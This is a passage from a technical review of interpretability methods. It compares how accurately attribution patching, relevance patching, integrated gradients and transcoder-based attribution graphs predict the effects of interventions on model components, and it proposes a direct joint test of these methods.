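The indirect-object results for these three models still support an error of roughly 10% to 23% on the most important heads. The ranges for facts are too wide to show whether attribution patching is worse on facts than on indirect objects. The same doubt applies to the fact results for the two larger models, where the five-step correction reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.8% to 56.9% in Gemma-2-9B.

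The median errors for heads are more reliable, because the one-step correction reduced them to between 0.5% and 1.3%. Such small errors would be very unlikely if the reference were badly mismatched for a typical head. The result for head 11 in layer 4 also looks sound, because integrated gradients came close to the reference effects of the most important heads in that model and task.

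## How well attribution graphs predict interventions

An edge in an attribution graph predicts the effect of an intervention. If a source feature contributes 3 to a target's pre-activation and has no other route to it, switching the source off should lower the pre-activation by 3. An error in a graph's prediction may come from the transcoder rather than from linearization, which is the normal cause of such errors in attribution patching.

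Suppose a "Texas" signal in the residual stream makes an MLP add 10 to the logit for "Austin". The table covers graphs with one defect each and shows what happens when an experimenter deletes the signal.

| Defect | True change in logit | Graph's prediction | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder reproduces only 8 of the 10 | −10 | −8 | 2 |
| Transcoder reads a "Dallas" signal instead | −10 | 0 | 0 |
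| Fixed attention: the signal also draws a later head to a word that adds 5 | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| Fixed normalization: the deletion shortens the stream, which raises the rest of the logit by 1 | −9 | −10 | 0 |

Only the reconstruction error is visible in the graph. The other three graphs look complete.

The "Dallas" case can arise if the two signals nearly always occur together in the training data, because the transcoder can then predict the MLP's output from either one. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP. The collapsed chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features may be a real example, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that addition may be another. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution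 graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits, and nothing in transcoder training preserves a shape like a helix.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score traces influence all the way back from the output:

replacement = E / (E + R)

where E is the total influence of the token embeddings on the output and R is the total influence of the error nodes. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes and averages these shares, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

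For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 70% of its input from a token embedding and 30% from another error node. The embedding's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the error nodes account for the other 0.44, so the replacement score is 0.56. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7)/1.8, or about 0.76. It is higher because it gives the feature credit for the part of its input that the graph explains.

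The 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the graph from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The completeness scores are nearly the same, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from path length. On the Copenhagen prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If path lengths are the same here, and 80% and 78% of the influence survives each step, the paths keep 60% and 40% of it, which is close to the two replacement scores.

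Pruning lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Default pruning reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70.

Neither score measures linearization error, because both are computed on the unperturbed prompt with attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed. A perfect transcoder would leave no error nodes, so both scores would be 1, even on a multiple-choice question where the model finds the answer through attention.

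An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on GPT-2 shows that the replacement score can change independently of the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned a set of transcoders so that a model using them in place of its MLPs, with no error terms, would make predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. The share of variance that the transcoders failed to reconstruct barely changed, rising from 0.226 to 0.23. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for any one transcoder design, the replacement score was highly correlated with reconstruction error.

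### Ablating one feature at a time

To test whether graphs predict what happens in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so subtracting its output at each layer as the model runs could count some of the effect twice. For example, the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. In a method they call constrained patching, they instead calculate the altered MLP outputs once, in advance, and hold the MLPs to those values over a chosen range of layers. Later layers respond normally, apart from their attention patterns.

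One test ablated features and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to prune graphs, since the direct edge leaves out paths through other features.

The other test measured how much each ablation changed the activations of later features, as a fraction of their original values. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence scores and these effects was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and a value of 1 means they are identical. Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

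A correlation of 0.72 is high enough for graphs to be useful for choosing experiments, but it doesn't show that graphs correctly predict the size or direction of an effect. Influence scores ignore signs and the test used the absolute value of each effect, so reversing the sign of every edge in every graph would leave the correlation unchanged.

The case studies do test the direction of an intervention's effect. For "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths better than they support the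 exact arithmetic.

These experiments are also quite easy to pass. The researchers usually change a group of similar features together, and they try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they multiply them by negative numbers instead. If a graph's edges were accurate predictions, they wouldn't need to search for a strength that works. In a graph for completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", multiplying the feature for an acronym with A in second place by −1 had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one.

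### Perturbing the replacement model and the original

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change to the residual stream in both models at one token position. The change was a feature's encoder direction, a random direction, or the effect of altering an earlier feature. At every later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones, which gave two vectors per layer, one for each model's response.

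One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These two numbers are closely related. If c is the cosine similarity and k is the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's, then

error = 1 + k² − 2kc

assuming that the normalization divides by the squared length of the original's response. With c = 0.8, the error depends on k as follows:

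| Length ratio k | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 5.20 |

An error of 0.4 is therefore close to the lowest possible for responses that point in directions this different. After one layer, the replacement model's response is about the right size, and most of its error is in direction.

This changes over the following layers. The predicted and actual directions gradually diverge, but the predicted sizes can become catastrophically wrong. Predicting a response twice as large as the actual one gives a bigger error than predicting no response, even if the predicted direction is fairly accurate. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it.

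They suspect that the size errors arise because the replacement model keeps the normalization denominators fixed. In the original model, the denominators grow with the residual stream and so dampen a perturbation. If fixing them overstated the response by 10% per layer, the predicted response would be more than twice the true one after eight layers.

The explanation is plausible, given the large error that a single frozen denominator caused in GPT-2 small. But it can't be complete, because the size errors were worse for larger transcoders, and the denominators were frozen for transcoders of every size. Repeating the comparison with the denominators recomputed in the replacement model would show how much of the error comes from freezing them.

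Switching to per-layer transcoders didn't solve the problem. Their cosine similarities were broadly the same. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it then grew slightly faster for the largest transcoders.

The comparison also leaves out one source of error in the graph. During the test, the replacement model could activate features that were inactive on the original prompt. A graph has no nodes for those features by default, so its predictions could be worse than the replacement model's.

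### Tests that hold attention fixed

When Ameisen and colleagues compared the original model with the replacement, they froze the attention patterns in both. They also froze them in their feature interventions, using the patterns from the unperturbed run. This makes sense for checking the transcoders, because any disagreement must then come from something other than attention. But it prevents these tests from detecting the error from freezing attention, however large it is.

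In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. If they are right, the graph has a false negative, but removing the "National" features with attention fixed would still have little effect and so would appear to confirm the graph.

Freezing attention also makes direct edges almost certain to pass an intervention test. If the experimenter deletes the source and freezes the matrices that carry its output to the target, the target must change by nearly the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues say such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention extends to the target's own layer.

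Suppose that in an attribution graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the output logit. Suppressing A automatically lowers B, so the test of the graph is whether C and the logit also fall.

The ablation method may have affected the correlation of 0.72. Each ablation held the MLPs to precalculated values in the feature's own layer and the next two, which overwrote at least some of the knock-on effects there. For target features in those layers, the experiment therefore mostly tested direct edges. This could have raised the correlation, or lowered it because the influence scores include indirect paths that the ablation blocked. A separate correlation for features further apart would be more informative.

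Later researchers have kept this design. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of circuits that language-model agents use for memory, verified its circuits by switching features off or amplifying them in the replacement model. It froze attention patterns to isolate the MLP pathway. The results are evidence about that pathway, but they do not show whether the same interventions would work if the attention patterns of later heads could change.

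### An ablation test with nothing frozen

The most demanding independent test so far is in *DifFRACT*, which presents attribution graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that turns noise into an image over several steps. The model processes image patches and prompt tokens in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The graphs fix attention patterns and normalization denominators as usual, but the researchers did the ablations in the unmodified model, where both could change.

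For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They subtracted each feature's output in turn at one position, reran the model and recorded how much the pre-activations of the other 29 changed. This gave 870 ordered pairs per graph, although at most half could show an effect because features only act on later layers. They discarded pairs where both the prediction and the effect were essentially zero.

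| Target of the graph | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Range | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image feature | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text feature | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The Pearson correlations are higher because they depend heavily on the few pairs with the strongest influence, which the graphs predict well. Among the rest, pairs with the same predicted influence could differ in effect by a factor of ten or more. The researchers repeated the test on image features in two other models and found mean Spearman correlations of 0.62 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

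Larger graphs were only slightly better at predicting interventions. On a set of 30 targets, tripling the compute doubled the size of the pruned graphs but raised the Spearman correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69. Edge accuracy therefore seems to limit the predictions more than the number of features does.

The test also provides some evidence that a more complete graph doesn't necessarily predict interventions better. In the pruned graphs for text features, other features accounted for 84% of the target's pre-activation, excluding constant terms, and error nodes for about 4%. In the graphs for image features, the figures were 46% and 30%, yet these graphs ranked the effects of ablations better.

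The 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so they aren't a random sample. The researchers also used the graph to choose which features to ablate, so the test provides little evidence about false negatives. For example, a feature that acts mainly through attention might have low influence in the graph and never make the top 30.

Comparing the 0.68 for image features with the 0.72 from Ameisen and colleagues can't show whether freezing attention in the test makes much difference, because the two experiments used different kinds of model, transcoder and ablation, and selected features differently. Any of these differences could hide a large effect of attention or create a small apparent one.

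A direct comparison would use the same graphs and run each ablation twice in the original model, once with attention free to change and once with it fixed. No published study seems to have done this. The nearest evidence is Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiment with frozen attention patterns, but they patched the residual stream and didn't test graphs.

### Steering images with a graph

*DifFRACT* also tested whether graphs help researchers choose interventions that work. Image generators often draw an object in its usual colour when the prompt asks for another, such as a red stop sign instead of a white one. Suppressing a feature for red helps, but other features also associate the object with red. The researchers used a graph to find three of these and suppressed them along with the red feature. They compared this with simpler ways of choosing the three additional features, using eight prompts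 and 30 images per prompt. An annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

| Choice of companion features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64% | 0% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 77% | 22% |
| From the attribution graph | 82% | 14% |

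The graph did much better than suppressing the red feature alone. Its advantage in colour over choosing features that are often active together was small and not statistically significant, but it more clearly reduced how often the object was destroyed. The difference was larger on FLUX.1 dev, where a vision-language model judged the images that had originally come out red. There, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 82% of cases and destroyed the object in 7%, compared with 63% and 31% for features that are often active together.

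Attention and normalization could change in response to the interventions in these experiments, so the successful interventions worked in the real model. However, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, far outside its normal range. Results at that strength show that the graph can identify useful features, but not that its edges predict how much each one matters.

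## Do the methods go wrong on the same components?

Whether attribution patching would catch what attribution graphs miss, or vice versa, depends on which components each method gets wrong. Their error rates don't identify those components.

### Measuring joint error

For every component, a researcher needs one reference effect and an estimate of it from each method:

error₁ = reference effect − estimate₁  
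error₂ = reference effect − estimate₂

Two methods make a joint error on a component when their errors are both large and have the same sign. The comparison is fair only if both methods estimate the effect of the same intervention, with the same patch, prompt and output metric.

How much a second method helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two methods' errors across components. If both errors average zero and have variance σ², the error of the averaged estimate has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when ρ = 0 and leaves it unchanged when ρ = 1.

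Two methods' errors can easily correlate positively by accident, because both errors are measured against the same reference effect. If the methods produced unrelated random numbers with the same spread as the reference effects, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. A mistake in measuring the reference effect would also affect both errors.

Agreement in sign should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt often share a sign. If 75% of each method's errors are positive, two methods' errors will match in sign on 62.5% of components by chance (0.75² + 0.25²).

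For false negatives it is simpler to count misses. The researcher decides in advance which components count as important and how low an estimate must be to count as a miss. If the two methods miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of the important components, the fraction m₁₂ that both miss must satisfy

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ m₁₂ ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

and if the misses are independent, m₁₂ = m₁m₂. Two methods that each miss 10% can therefore have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10%, and independence gives 1%. With 1,000 important components, the possibilities look like this:

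| Overlap of the misses | Missed by both | Found by exactly one | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Independent | 10 | 180 | 990 |
| Partly shared | 40 | 120 | 960 |
| Identical | 100 | 0 | 900 |

When two methods miss the same important components, their agreement is weaker evidence that a component is unimportant. Suppose a model has 1,000 important components and 9,000 unimportant ones, and each method gives low scores to 100 of the important components and all of the unimportant ones. A low score from one method leaves a 1.1% chance that the component is important (100 out of 9,100). A low score from the second method reduces this to 0.11% (10 out of 9,010) if the misses are independent, but leaves it at 1.1% if they are identical.

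The two methods agree on 98.2% of all components in the independent case and on 100% in the identical case. Agreement is highest when the second method adds no information, so a researcher can't use a high agreement rate to rule out shared failure.

Misses can also overlap because some components are hard for any method. Suppose 80% of components are easy and 20% are hard, and each method misses 1% of the easy ones and 46% of the hard ones. Each method then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, two methods will both miss 4.2% of components, over four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. A raised joint rate therefore doesn't prove that the methods mishandle the same nonlinearity.

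### Two scores from one gradient

Gradient attribution and attribution patching share errors because both scores depend on the gradient. For an activation x and a patch δ, the scores are x·∇M and δ·∇M. If both use the gradient from the same run and the component is a single neuron, a slope of zero makes both scores zero, so any false negative it causes occurs in both methods.

If the intervention is deletion, δ equals −x, so the two methods predict the same change and make identical errors. Their agreement therefore does almost nothing to rule out errors caused by saturation.

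Comparing a tangent estimate with a frozen one is more informative. Both can miss a large shift in attention when the softmax is saturated, but they can differ greatly at a normalization layer.

### Relevance patching

The closest controlled comparison is between attribution patching and relevance patching, which uses the same formula and amount of compute but different backward rules. The table shows the rules Jafari and colleagues used in their experiments.

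| Part of the model | Attribution patching | Relevance patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization denominator | differentiated | held constant | held constant |
| Activation function | differentiated | one factor held constant | replaced by a transcoder |
| Product of two MLP branches | differentiated | gradient halved | replaced by a transcoder |
| Attention pattern | differentiated | differentiated | held constant |

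Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. The halving applies only to Qwen2 and Gemma 2, because GPT-2 and Pythia don't have two branches to multiply.

The last row matters most here. Jafari and colleagues list a rule that holds attention patterns constant, but they didn't use it in these experiments. Their results are therefore evidence about normalization and MLPs, and don't show what freezing attention would do. Later versions of relevance patching do use the rule, including the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

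The rule for activation functions uses the fact that GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Relevance patching holds Φ(z) constant, which gives a straight line from the origin through the starting point instead of a tangent. For a single GELU, the two estimates compare as follows:

| Change in z | True change in output | Tangent | Φ held constant |
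|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 → 0 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| −0.75 → 1 | +1.01 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| −2 → 2 | +2.00 | −0.34 | +0.09 |
| 2 → −2 | −2.00 | −4.34 | −3.91 |

GELU is lowest near −0.75, so the tangent there is flat and misses both changes. The relevance rule is exact for the first, as it is for any change to zero. When the input moves from −2 to 2, both estimates miss nearly all of the effect, and for the reverse move both are about twice the true size. So the two methods can err separately or together on the same neuron, depending on where the patch starts and ends.

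Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and relevance patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, swapping the two names to make each contrasting prompt. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, using a logit difference as the metric, and calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the effects from activation patching. Each cell gives attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

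| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
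| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

Relevance patching has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods do well.

The MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large are the best evidence that the two methods can fail in different places. Attribution patching's estimates there are unrelated to the measured effects (0.006), while relevance patching's follow them closely (0.956). If two sets of estimates have correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the same reference, their correlation with each other must lie within

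ρ₁ρ₂ ± √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

For these MLP outputs, that gives a range of −0.29 to 0.30. The two methods must therefore disagree about most of the variation between components, and a researcher who ran both would have noticed the disagreement.

Jafari and colleagues found that attribution patching is unreliable at the first MLP in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M, and that relevance patching is much closer there. A single extreme estimate can greatly distort a Pearson correlation, so the low correlation in GPT-2 Large could come mostly from that MLP, and attribution patching was not necessarily wrong about the others. A Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so it can't reveal a joint error in which both methods halve every effect.

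For GPT-2 and Pythia, the two methods differ only in how they treat normalization and GELU, so one or both of these must explain the improvement. The results don't separate their effects. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small didn't clearly make attribution patching of the residual stream more accurate, which suggests that the GELU rule matters more. Running relevance patching with one rule at a time would settle this.

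On Qwen2-7B, by contrast, relevance patching has its lowest correlation for all three kinds of component, and attribution patching has its lowest for two of them. For this model, the formula allows a correlation anywhere from −0.69 to 0.94 between the two methods' residual-stream estimates, so the methods could be wrong about the same components or about different ones.

Comparing how the two methods' accuracy ranks the eight models gives a rough measure of whether both are less accurate on the same models. The rank correlation, calculated from Jafari and colleagues' table but not reported by them, is 0.64 for the residual stream, 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.14 for MLP outputs. With only eight models these numbers are very imprecise, but they are consistent with the idea that changing the rules for MLPs moves the errors at MLP outputs, while whatever makes attention hard to linearize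 affects both methods.

### Comparisons without a reference effect

Other researchers have compared relevance patching with integrated gradients. If two methods estimate the same effect but disagree about a component, at least one of them must be wrong. However, comparing them can't reveal the same error in both, because they would still agree.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the same components with both methods on six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The paper then built a circuit for each task from the components that were in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. It compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components in the two circuits combined. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23, which means that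 circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their components. For individual MLP neurons, the index was 0.16. Integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks overlapped much more, with an index of 0.56.

The methods disagree a lot, but not all of the disagreement is error. The version of integrated gradients in this study moves all the inputs together, so its scores include interactions that relevance patching isn't designed to measure. It also selects mostly MLP blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

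*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found much closer agreement in Pythia-1B, where relevance patching and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. This version of integrated gradients varied only the MLP activation being tested and kept the others fixed, which is closer to what relevance patching estimates. The paper also patched neurons after the activation function, where even ordinary attribution patching is usually accurate.

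All 18 neurons in their final circuit were in the top 35 under both methods. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers used relevance patching to choose the candidates and only then tested them by intervention. A neuron that both methods scored near zero would never have been tested, so it couldn't have appeared in the final circuit as a counterexample. Any study that checks only the highest-scoring components has this problem.

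Comparing the quality of whole circuits doesn't help much either in telling whether the methods go wrong on the same components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that relevance patching needed only about 200 neurons to get a nearly complete circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and that it beat integrated gradients in almost all settings. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the same heads and neurons with gradients, attribution patching and several other methods, then removed or restored the top-ranked ones in turn. Both studies score each ranking as a whole, so two rankings could get the same score whether they miss the same neuron or different ones.

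### Tasks that are hard for both methods

Attribution patching and the interaction-aware method of Edin and colleagues also seem to have difficulty with the same combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang give both methods' errors on 13 combinations, and the rank correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.85. They don't report this correlation, but readers can calculate it from their main results table.

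The 0.85 is a correlation between the methods' average errors on each task, so it doesn't show whether they make errors on the same components. Suppose a hard task has two important heads, and each method has an error of 0.6 on a different head and none on the other. Both methods have an average error of 0.3 on the task, but they share no errors. If both also do well on easy tasks, their task averages will be strongly correlated.

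The shared reference could also produce some of the correlation. Factual prompts account for the five largest errors of the interaction-aware method and five of the six largest for attribution patching. On these prompts, integrated gradients also failed to converge to the reported reference effects, which suggests a mismatch in the reference experiment that would raise both methods' errors. Without the factual prompts, the rank correlation falls to 0.52, with only eight combinations left.

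Zhang and Wang's results on finding the right heads are more useful, because the limits on joint misses apply to them. They measured how many of the five heads with the largest reference effects each method ranked in its top five. The last two columns are calculated from those numbers.

| Model and task | Missed by attribution patching | Missed by interaction-aware method | Possible joint misses | If independent |
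|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 12.4% | 25.2% | 0–12.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 22.4% | 32.4% | 0–22.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 30.5% | 32.8% | 0–30.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52.7% | 70.9% | 23.6–52.7% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.8% | 75.6% | 29.4–53.8% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 70.9% | 39.6–68.7% | 48.7% |

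On the facts task, the two methods miss so many heads that they must miss some of the same ones. In Pythia-410M, at least 40% of the true top five heads are missing from both methods' top fives. This minimum is below the 49% expected if the misses were independent, so it isn't evidence of a shared cause. On the other tasks, the two methods could have no misses in common. A method can also leave a head out of its top five because it overrates other heads, even if its estimate for that head is accurate.

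A smaller test by Zhang and Wang shows how methods share an error when they treat a nonlinearity in the same way. On Pythia-410M, they compared attribution patching with the interaction-aware method and with their reimplementation of AtP*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues. The table gives the median errors.

| Component | Attribution patching | AtP* | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
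| Attention heads | 4.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Neurons before activation | 35.2% | 33.8% | 31.4% |

Both alternatives change how gradients pass through attention and reduce the error for heads by more than a third, but they barely help with neurons. They can correct the slope downstream of a neuron, but all three methods multiply it by the same factor, the slope of the neuron's own activation function. If that factor is badly wrong, all three estimates will usually be wrong in the same direction. An attribution graph replaces the activation function with a transcoder, so it doesn't share this particular error.

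### What a direct test would look like

We found no study that tests gradient attribution, attribution patching and attribution graphs on the same units against the same reference effect, though one may exist. Researchers could run such a test with existing tools.

Transcoder features are the natural unit of comparison, because attribution graphs already use them as nodes and the other methods can score them too. To patch a feature in the original model, the experimenter multiplies its decoder vector by the change in its activation and adds the result to the MLP's output. Attribution patching estimates the effect as the dot product of this added vector with the gradient at the MLP's output. Gradient times input uses the feature's activation instead of the change, so it needs a separate comparison in which the feature is deleted.

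A graph's influence scores won't work here because they are unsigned and aren't in units of the output metric. Instead, the researcher would sum the signed contributions of all paths from the feature to the logit difference, then multiply the total by the fractional change in the feature's activation. A feature that is inactive on the starting prompt has no node in the default graph, so its estimate is zero.

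The prompts should include cases where each method has a reason to fail:

- Subject-verb agreement, where the model can attend to the same position in both prompts.
- Multiple-choice questions with the same options but a different correct answer, where attention has to move.
- Questions about familiar and invented people, where features for declining to answer switch on or off.

For each feature, the experimenter would run the patch twice in the original model, once with everything free to respond and once with attention patterns fixed at their unpatched values. The first run gives the reference effect, and the difference between the two shows how much of it depends on changes in attention. Repeating both runs with normalization denominators fixed would show how much depends on changes in normalization.

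The sample has to include features that every method scores near zero, since those are the only ones that all the methods could miss. Important features may be very rare among them, so patching every feature active on either prompt is safest. With 26 layers, 15 tokens and 50 such features per token in each layer, there are 19,500 features to patch, which takes 39,000 runs across the two attention conditions. Fifty pairs of prompts would take about 2 million runs, which is feasible for a small model and short prompts.

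The analysis should compare features with similar reference effects and patch sizes, so that a few hard features don't inflate the joint miss rate. It should also treat each pair of prompts as one observation when calculating uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching's errors recur on the same heads from prompt to prompt, so thousands of features from a few similar prompts would make the estimate look more precise than it is. So the prompts should come from many templates.

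Suppose attribution patching and the graph each miss 10% of the important features. A joint miss rate of 8% within these matched groups would be strong evidence of shared failure. A rate near 1% would mean each method catches most of what the other misses, and a rate well below 1% would mean they complement each other.

The run with frozen attention could then identify the cause. If saturated attention is responsible, freezing attention should remove most of the effect of the features both methods miss, and both estimates should be close to the effect that remains. If the effect survives, something else must be the cause, such as a feature threshold. Large errors with opposite signs would be evidence against shared failure, even if both methods were wrong about the same features.
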